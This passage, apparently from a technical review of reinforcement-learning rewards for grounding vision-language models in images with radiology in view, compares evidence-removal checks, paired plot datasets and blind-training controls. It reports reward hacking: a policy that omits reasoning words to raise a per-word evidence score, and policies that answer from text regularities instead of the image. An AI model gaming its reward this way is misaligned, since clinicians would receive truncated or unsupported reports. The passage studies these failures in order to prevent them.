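where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If m is near 1, the answer depends much more on the proposed region than on the others. If m is 0, it depends on them equally.

Suppose a policy reports a left pleural effusion. Removing the left lung base lowers the log-probability of that answer by 2.0, while removing three other regions lowers it by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Then m is almost 1. If removing the left lung base lowered it by only 0.4, m would be 0.

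The reward is

R = A · ½(1 + tanh(m/0.2)) + 0.1m,

where A is a score for correctness. If we simplify A to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a correct answer earns about the full reward when m is near 1 and half of it when m is 0. When m is −0.5, it earns about −0.04. A wrong answer that depends strongly on the region earns 0.1. As with Xu's penalty, a policy can therefore earn more for a wrong answer than for a correct one.

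This matters when the proposed region isn't the real evidence. The regions are object boxes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and were not drawn for the question being asked. In a test on 500 counting questions, removing the box mattered more than removing other regions only 63.4% of the time. With blank images, the figure was 40.4%, so the measure responds to image content. For yes/no questions about whether an object is present, the figure was 55.0%. Chest X-rays might be harder still, because "no effusion" depends on the appearance of both lung bases and a normal report depends on the whole film.

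A policy that responded to the removal of any region would gain little, because the method alters the comparison regions in the same way. The policy has to respond to the right region, so this check is harder to pass without using the image than one that covers random squares. But a policy can find the right region and still misread it. Given a picture of a rickshaw, it could look for the vehicle and answer "two tyres" from habit. Removing the rickshaw would reduce its support for that answer, so m would be high even if the picture showed three tyres, and only the answer key would penalise the mistake.

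### Did the evidence reward improve perception?

The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on nine public benchmarks from 61.2% to 67.1%. FREAK is a useful independent test because its pictures contradict common expectations, so guessing from habit usually gives the wrong answer. Accuracy on it rose from 12.2% to 26.4%. But SophiaVL-R1, which scores the written reasoning without testing regions of the image, reached 24.2% on the same test, so the gain may not require an evidence check.

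A more controlled comparison used Qwen3.5-9B, with the same data and number of steps. The untrained model averaged 62.5%, training on correct answers alone gave 61.2%, and adding the evidence reward gave 73.8%. Adding the evidence reward improved on training on correct answers alone by 20.2 points on a benchmark of visual illusions and invented content and 13.9 on spatial questions, but by only 4.0 on counting and 0.2 on a benchmark of simple visual details.

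The largest advantage, 39.7 points, was on MMMU, a set of university-level questions from many subjects. Training on correct answers alone had lowered the model's MMMU score from 66.2% to 36.0%, and the evidence reward raised it to 75.7%. Better perception is unlikely to explain all of that difference. The evidence reward may also have prevented damage to general abilities, for example by providing a learning signal when every answer in a group was correct, which ordinary GRPO does not.

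A policy can exploit the check if the evidence score is averaged over the words of the reasoning instead of applied to the final answer. In one variant that did this, the policy learned to omit words that depended little on the region. Its reasoning on counting questions shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the standard version. When asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote only "The beds/2". The variant earned a higher training reward than the standard version, but its average gain on the benchmarks was slightly lower (10.6 points against 11.3).

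The shorter output was still fairly accurate, so the failure matters most when people need the explanation. Readers need almost all of the text in a radiology report, and a reward averaged over its words could make the policy drop necessary statements that are only weakly tied to a region of the image. Scoring each finding separately and penalising omissions would be safer, but it would require a region and a reliable answer for every finding.

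None of these studies trained a policy to write radiology reports. The table compares what their checks can constrain and how far independent measures support those checks.

| Check in the reward | What a policy must do to score well | What the check leaves free | Is there an independent test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for surviving a frame shuffle | Give a different answer to the shuffled clip | Whether the answer follows from the events | Yes, accuracy on intact clips, which fell |
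| Different output when the image is covered | React to the covering | Whether intact images lead to different answers | Yes, benchmarks and a count of perception errors, though some benchmarks need little from the image |
| Less uncertainty with the image | Become more certain when the image is present | Whether the answer is correct or the details are relevant | Partly, since the gains are small or the comparison includes a correctness reward |
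| Description that suffices for a blind reader | Lead the reader to the correct answer | Details that the question doesn't test | Yes, benchmarks, with mixed results |
| Checklist with a reward and a gate | Answer simple questions, some of which need the image | Whether the main answer uses the same evidence | Yes, benchmarks and a count of perception errors, both of which improved |
| Removal of the proposed evidence | Depend more on that region than on others | Whether the policy reads the region correctly | Yes, benchmarks, though better perception may not explain all the gains |

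## Can the training tasks make looking necessary?

A grader that cannot see the image can still reward a policy for using it, if the questions leave no other way to earn the reward. Ye and colleagues found that ordinary geometry questions had taught their models surprisingly little about diagrams, so they changed the questions instead of adding a check to the reward. They kept the reward simple, with half a point for matching the answer key and half for the right format.

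### What ordinary geometry training improved

In their geometry experiment, training on grey canvases produced about half the gain of training on real diagrams for the 3-billion-parameter model, and over three quarters for the 7-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, training with no image produced 57% of the gain from real diagrams, and training with a written description of each diagram produced 72%.

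Ye and colleagues tested the models on simple plots of labelled points to find out which skills had improved. In the easiest task, cued readout, a mark shows the model where to look and the model reads off a value. In find-and-bind, the question names a point, such as K8, and the model has to find it first. In discovery, the question gives only a relation, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate", so the model has to work out which point it needs.

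Training the smaller model on real diagrams raised its score on cued readout by 14.3 percentage points, but training it on grey canvases raised the score almost as much, by 13.8 points. On find-and-bind, training on real diagrams raised the score by 1.8 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and training on grey canvases lowered it by 2.8. So the model got better at reading a value when told where to look, whether or not its training included pictures, but hardly any better at finding things.

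The larger model did learn something from the diagrams. Its find-and-bind score rose by 3.5 points (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8) after training on real diagrams, while the change after training on grey canvases was indistinguishable from zero.

### When longer training makes grounding worse

Ye and colleagues also trained the smaller model for 400 steps with real diagrams throughout. The table shows two runs. The last two columns give the share of find-and-bind pairs solved. Each pair is two plots with the same question but different answers, and the model must get both right to solve it.

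| Steps | Geometry accuracy, run 1 | Geometry accuracy, run 2 | Pairs solved, run 1 | Pairs solved, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

Both runs ended far above the starting model on geometry, but scored 4 to 5 points below it at finding a named point. This decline was hard to detect from geometry accuracy. In the first run, geometry accuracy was almost the same at step 400 as at step 100, although 137 of the 601 answers had changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

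In this case, a developer could have avoided most of the damage by keeping the version that scored best on geometry. Geometry accuracy peaked at step 200, when the models could still find points about as well as before training.

It isn't clear what caused the loss. These runs were longer than the 100-step runs, but they also updated the vision encoder, used unfiltered questions and had a different reward. Repeating them with a frozen encoder would be a good first test.

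Some related errors probably did not come from the training images. Three runs trained on grey canvases each failed 45 to 51 pairs that the starting model had solved, mostly the same ones. On 40 plots where all three were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 39 times. For 29 of those 39, at least one run trained on real diagrams also gave that answer.

### Auditing a training question

Ye and colleagues propose that a good training question is one the model needs the image to answer and gets right sometimes but not always. They call this combination visual resolvability.

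To measure how much the image helps, they had the untrained 7-billion-parameter model answer each question 16 times with the image and 16 times without. The benefit of the image is b − q, where b is the share of correct answers with the image and q is the share without it. Suppose the model answers one question about a chest X-ray correctly 10 times with the image and 9 times without it, and another 6 times with the image and never without it. The benefits are 0.06 and 0.38, so the second question is better for teaching the model to look, even though the model gets it right less often. With only 16 answers of each kind, a difference of one or two correct answers could easily be due to chance, so the average over a dataset is more reliable than the figure for a single question.

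The second property matters because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers. If each answer is correct with probability p, a group of five contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵.

This is 94% when p is 0.5 and 76% when p is 0.25, but only 1.5% when p is 0.003.

Developers often filter medical questions by difficulty, which addresses only the second property. Huang and colleagues kept only questions that a smaller model answered correctly in one to seven of 16 tries. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026) describes dropping medical questions that a model answered correctly at least seven times out of eight. If a model can guess the answer from a question's wording about a third of the time, the question passes either filter.

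The same kind of audit works for benchmarks, but it has to allow for guessing. Without images, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK, a set of perception tasks, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. Subtracting the score expected from random guessing before comparing accuracies lowers these figures to 27% and 66%, so BLINK depends on its images much more than the raw figures suggest.

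### Moving one point

The new training questions come from a program that draws labelled points on a coordinate grid. One plot has eight points, with K8 the lowest at (−1, −1). The question is "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?", and the answer is −1. In the plot's twin, K8 is at (6, −1). It is still the lowest point and the question is the same, but the answer is now 6.

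A model that ignores the image and always picks its most probable answer gives the same answer to both plots. That answer can't be both −1 and 6, so the model never solves a pair, however well it has learned which answers are common. (If it instead guessed at random among the 14 possible coordinates, it would solve about one pair in 200.)

Only a third of the pairs work like K8. In another third, the change alters the answer, for example by making a different point the lowest. In the rest, the image changes but the answer stays the same. A policy therefore can't succeed just by reacting to any change in the picture, as it can under some rewards for image use.

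The training set has 2,880 prompts from 720 such pairs, with 8 or 12 points per plot. Half ask for a coordinate, and half ask only which point fits the description. The pairing keeps the wording from predicting the answer. The reward doesn't use the pairing, since GRPO scores the answers to each plot separately. In the audit, the untrained model got only 133 of 46,080 answers (0.3%) right without the image. For 93% of the prompts, the image helped and the model was right only some of the time.

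### What the policy learned

Ye and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on these prompts and tested it on new plots with 20 points, more than any training plot had. All the numbers below are from tests with the real plots.

| Task | Before training | 30 steps, grey canvases | 30 steps, real plots | 100 steps, real plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cued readout | 61.0% | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
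| Find-and-bind | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Discovery | 42.5% | 38.5% | 74.0% | 87.5% |
| Naming the point that fits | 82.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

Discovery accuracy more than doubled. The model also improved on cued readout and find-and-bind, although the training set contained neither. Across four random seeds, training on real plots beat training on grey canvases by an average of 35 points, and the difference hardly varied.

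Discovery on plots with 12 and 20 points kept improving until about step 75, even though the average training reward had already passed 0.97 by step 13.

The vision encoder stayed frozen, so the language model received the same visual tokens for a given plot before and after training and learned to use them better. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in their game-playing model.

The model trained on real plots can't answer the discovery questions without seeing the plot. When grey canvases replaced the test plots, it got every question wrong. That score is slightly misleading, because the model's default answer was 0, which is never a correct coordinate in these plots. On a larger test set with no images, every model scored about 7%, close to the one in 14 expected from guessing.

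The run on grey canvases is a weaker control than it seems, because its policy almost never answered correctly and so had very little to learn from after learning the format. The comparison shows that the policy needed the plots to earn the reward, but not what would happen if it could earn the same reward another way.

To test that, a third version of the training kept the plots and added a description of each one to the prompt. A larger model wrote the descriptions without being given the question, but they often contained the answer. From the description alone, the untrained model could answer 58% of discovery questions about 8-point plots and 44.5% about 12-point plots. By step 30, the policies trained with and without descriptions were both getting 97 to 99% of their training questions right. But on 20-point plots with no description, the discovery accuracy of the policy trained with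 descriptions had risen by only 12.0 percentage points, compared with 32.3 for the policy trained without them.

This is probably the paper's most important result for anyone who trains on medical images. Both policies received the images and the same kind of reward, and their scores were almost the same, but one learned far less about using the images because its prompts often gave the answer away. Clinical notes in the prompt, such as "known left effusion, follow-up", could also give the answer away.

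### Keeping ordinary skills

Training only on plots damaged other abilities. Ye and colleagues therefore mixed the plots with ViRL39K, a public collection of ordinary questions about images, and trained on each mixture for 30 steps. The discovery gains here are measured on a separate set of 20-point plots.

| Share of constructed prompts | Gain in discovery | ViRL39K accuracy | MathVista accuracy | BLINK accuracy |
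|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 50.9% | 68.2% | 53.6% |
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% | not given | not given |
| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% | 69.6% | 54.7% |
| Two thirds | +27.0 points | 52.2% | not given | not given |
| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% | 53.2% | 45.7% |

When one third of the training prompts were constructed, the policy got 83% of the full gain in discovery and stayed level with the untrained model on ordinary questions. It was about 3 points less accurate on ViRL39K than the policy trained only on ordinary questions, so it missed some of the improvement from ordinary training. Each mixture was run only once, so small differences between them mean little.

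The policy trained only on constructed prompts did worse on ViRL39K mainly on multiple-choice questions, where it scored 32.5% and the other policies scored about 65%. On the remaining questions, it scored within 5 points of the other policies. Its training answers were coordinates and point labels, so it may have stopped answering with option letters. If so, part of the drop comes from the answer format, and adding a few ordinary questions to the training data might prevent that part.

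### How far does the result reach?

The skill carried over to other coordinate plots. On find-and-bind pairs that Ye and colleagues had built before the training set, the share solved rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. It carried over less well to other formats. Scores on a separate cued-readout test with differently drawn plots rose by at most 5 points, and scores on a table-reading test had no room to rise.

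There is little evidence that perception improved more broadly. The policy trained on the one-third mixture gained only 1.1 points on BLINK, and there were no tests on medical images. All the trained models came from one family, Qwen2.5-VL, although the 3-billion-parameter version also improved, from 24.5% to 54.5% on discovery in 30 steps.

Building pairs doesn't guarantee success either. A second constructed training set, with 3,000 pairs, improved cued readout by 15 to 23 points in four set-ups but didn't improve scores on the find-and-bind test. The training questions apparently need to exercise the particular skill the developer wants.

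### A question can need its image and still reward guessing

Searching existing datasets for questions that need their images would be easier than building new questions, but Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *SeePhys Pro* why it may not be enough. They had GPT-5-mini select about 8,000 physics questions and 22,000 mathematics questions that can't be answered without the image. They then trained models on each set, once with the real images and once with black ones.

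Training on black images still improved Qwen3-VL-4B's scores on the physics test, and by more than training on real images did. The test has several versions of each problem, from all text to a single picture. The model started with 9.9% on the text version and 6.4% on the picture version. Training with real images raised these scores to 18.3% and 10.8%, and training with black images raised them to 20.9% and 13.0%.

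Xiang and colleagues note that the gap between the text and picture versions widened from 3.5 points to 7.5 and 7.9. Most of the increase comes from the higher scores. The model solved 65% as many picture problems as text problems before training, and 59% and 62% as many afterwards, so its performance on pictures relative to text changed little. On some other physics benchmarks, training with real images was clearly better.

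Their explanation is that a large set of questions has regularities a policy can learn, even when each question is unanswerable without its image. For example, if the answer key is usually "left" when a question asks which side an effusion is on, a policy can learn to answer "left" without the image. Practice on text can also improve general skills, such as choosing the right equation. The gains came from the text, since they shrank as Xiang and colleagues deleted more of it from the training questions. When they deleted all of it, the gain on MathVerse fell from about 27 points to almost zero.

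An audit of the untrained model can miss this problem because the model may not yet have learned that "left" is the common answer. A blind training run is a better test because the policy can learn any such regularity during the run. In the coordinate task, the policy trained on grey canvases still got only 2 to 5% of its answers right after 30 steps, so the training set apparently contained few regularities to learn.

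### Selecting examples by how much the image helps

Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, select examples by a measurement instead of another model's opinion. For each training example, they compute

score = (loss without the image) − (loss with the image),

where the loss is lower when the model gives the correct response a higher probability. If the correct answer is a single word with a probability of 0.2 without the image and 0.8 with it, the score is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A score near zero means the image adds nothing. Dong and colleagues treat a negative score as a sign of a bad label, as in one example where the answer was "yes" to whether an indoor scene was outdoors.

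They group the examples by type of question and keep those with the highest scores in each group. Training on 15% of LLaVA-665K, a large collection of image instructions, matched the average benchmark performance of the full set (100.2%), while a random 15% reached 94.2%. On a smaller collection, their selection reached 115.8% of full-data performance. Without the grouping, the LLaVA-665K result fell to 97.0%, probably because some types of question then dominated the selection.

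These results come from supervised training, where the model imitates given responses. The benchmarks measure accuracy with the image present, so they don't show that the models came to depend on images more. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, models trained on the selected data scored lower than those trained on the full data, at 86.0% against 86.4% for the larger collection and 82.0% against 85.7% for the smaller one.

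For radiology, I expect the negative scores to be the main difficulty, because a correct label can also produce one. Suppose a film shows a faint nodule that the model fails to detect, and the model gives "nodule" a probability of 0.10 without the film and 0.05 with it. The score is −0.69, so the method discards the example, although the model needs to learn from films like this. Sending such cases to a radiologist would be safer than deleting them.

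Some developers already combine selection with rewriting. According to *LightDecision-1* (2026), its developers removed visual examples that a model could solve from the text. Questions about photographs in *Zooming without Zooming v2* (2026) originally refer to coloured outlines on the image, and the developers replaced these with descriptions where possible, so that the policy has to find the relevant objects itself. This change is much like the step from cued readout to the harder tasks with plots.

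### What would a radiology version need?

A radiology version could pair two chest X-rays that have the same question and the same indication, such as "shortness of breath, possible effusion", but different findings. If one showed a left effusion and the other a right effusion, the policy couldn't tell them apart from the text. The answers for each indication would also have to be balanced across the dataset, or the policy could learn that a certain indication usually means a left effusion.

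The labels would have to come from the films, because reports leave out some findings. The findings also have to be learnable. If the starting model never detects faint nodules, every answer in a group will be wrong, so it would be better to begin with more obvious nodules.

Pairing removes clues in the text but can leave other clues in the image. The easiest pairs to collect are films of two different patients, which differ in many ways besides the finding. Patients with effusions may more often have catheters or lie in bed for the X-ray, and a policy could learn to use those signs instead.

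Two films of the same patient would have fewer such differences. *Attention Consistent Longitudinal Medical Visual Question Answering Guided by Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses Medical-Diff-VQA, a dataset of 164,223 samples built from pairs of studies of the same patient in MIMIC-CXR. Its questions ask what changed between the two studies, so developers would need to replace them with one that can be asked about each film separately. The indication may also have changed between visits.

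Editing an X-ray would allow the closest match. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), Xing, Rasal and colleagues built a model that makes localised changes to chest X-rays, and used its images to detect and reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. But generated X-rays can have visible faults. For *GazeVaLM* (2026), a radiologist had to remove those with distorted anatomy or stray text. A policy might learn to recognise the editing instead of the disease and, for example, answer "no effusion" whenever part of a lung looks unnaturally smooth.

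A suitable control is a similar edit that doesn't change the answer. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) tests existing models this way, comparing the erasure of a lesion with an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the same image. A training set could include both kinds of edit, much as the coordinate plots include changes that don't affect the answer.

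Artificial scenes could be an intermediate step between plots and X-rays. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) presents CLEVR-Radiology, a set of pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders described in the style of radiology reports, such as "The right cube demonstrates blue color." Because a program draws each scene, developers could get a complete list of its "findings" and measure exactly what a policy's report leaves out or invents.

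### Has anyone tried it?

The closest attempt is CORAL, a medical model that Zafar and colleagues trained with a bonus for changing its answer when shown a lookalike image. They collected 5,778 pairs by searching for the most similar image with a different recorded answer. Each recorded answer is for the dataset's question about that image, and Zafar and colleagues don't describe requiring the two questions to match. If the questions differ, the right answer to the original question may be the same for both images, and the bonus then rewards a mistake. In all three sources of pairs, the highest similarity rounds to 1.00, which suggests that some pairs may even be the same picture with different questions.

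CORAL was about 7 points more accurate than the starting model. But its lead was just as large when a grey square replaced the image (51.0% against 43.5%), so the gain may have come mostly from the text. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that three of the four test benchmarks also supplied training pairs. Training on the same questions with grey images would show how much the images contributed.

Other medical work changes one side of a preference pair. The lesion-erasure study describes MMedPO, which adds noise to the region of a lesion to create the worse example. *CheXPO* (2025) keeps the chest X-ray and changes the text, such as from "left lung opacity" to "right lung opacity". The changes should go in both directions equally often, to keep a model from learning to recognise altered wording.

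Outside medicine, *DeFacto* (2025) removes the evidence from an image and rewards the answer "Unknown". That reward wouldn't suit a film with its effusion erased, because the right answer would be that there is no effusion. *Same or Not?* (2025) uses GRPO to train models to decide whether two photographs show the same object. ViCrit, which Ye and colleagues name among the closest precedents for their approach, puts a small error into a caption and rewards the model for finding it using the image. A radiology version could plant errors in reports, although a model could detect some of them from the text alone, such as an impression that contradicts the findings.

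### From questions to whole reports

Pairs would be less effective with a reward for whole reports. Suppose two films differ only in an effusion, and each report's other nine statements match the reference. Getting the effusion wrong lowers GREEN only from 1 to 0.9, and variation in the other statements could easily hide that drop. A direct question about the effusion gives a much clearer signal. It is unknown whether a policy trained on such questions would also write better reports, but testing this would take fairly few resources.

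Balanced pairs also change how common a finding appears to be. Suppose 10% of ordinary films show an effusion. If a third of the training films come from pairs in which half the films show one, the overall share rises to 23%, and the policy may report effusions too often. Pairs that differ in the side or size of an effusion would avoid this if all their films show one, but they wouldn't teach the policy to tell an effusion from a clear lung. A developer who needs both kinds of pair should check the rate of false findings on an ordinary, unbalanced set of patients.
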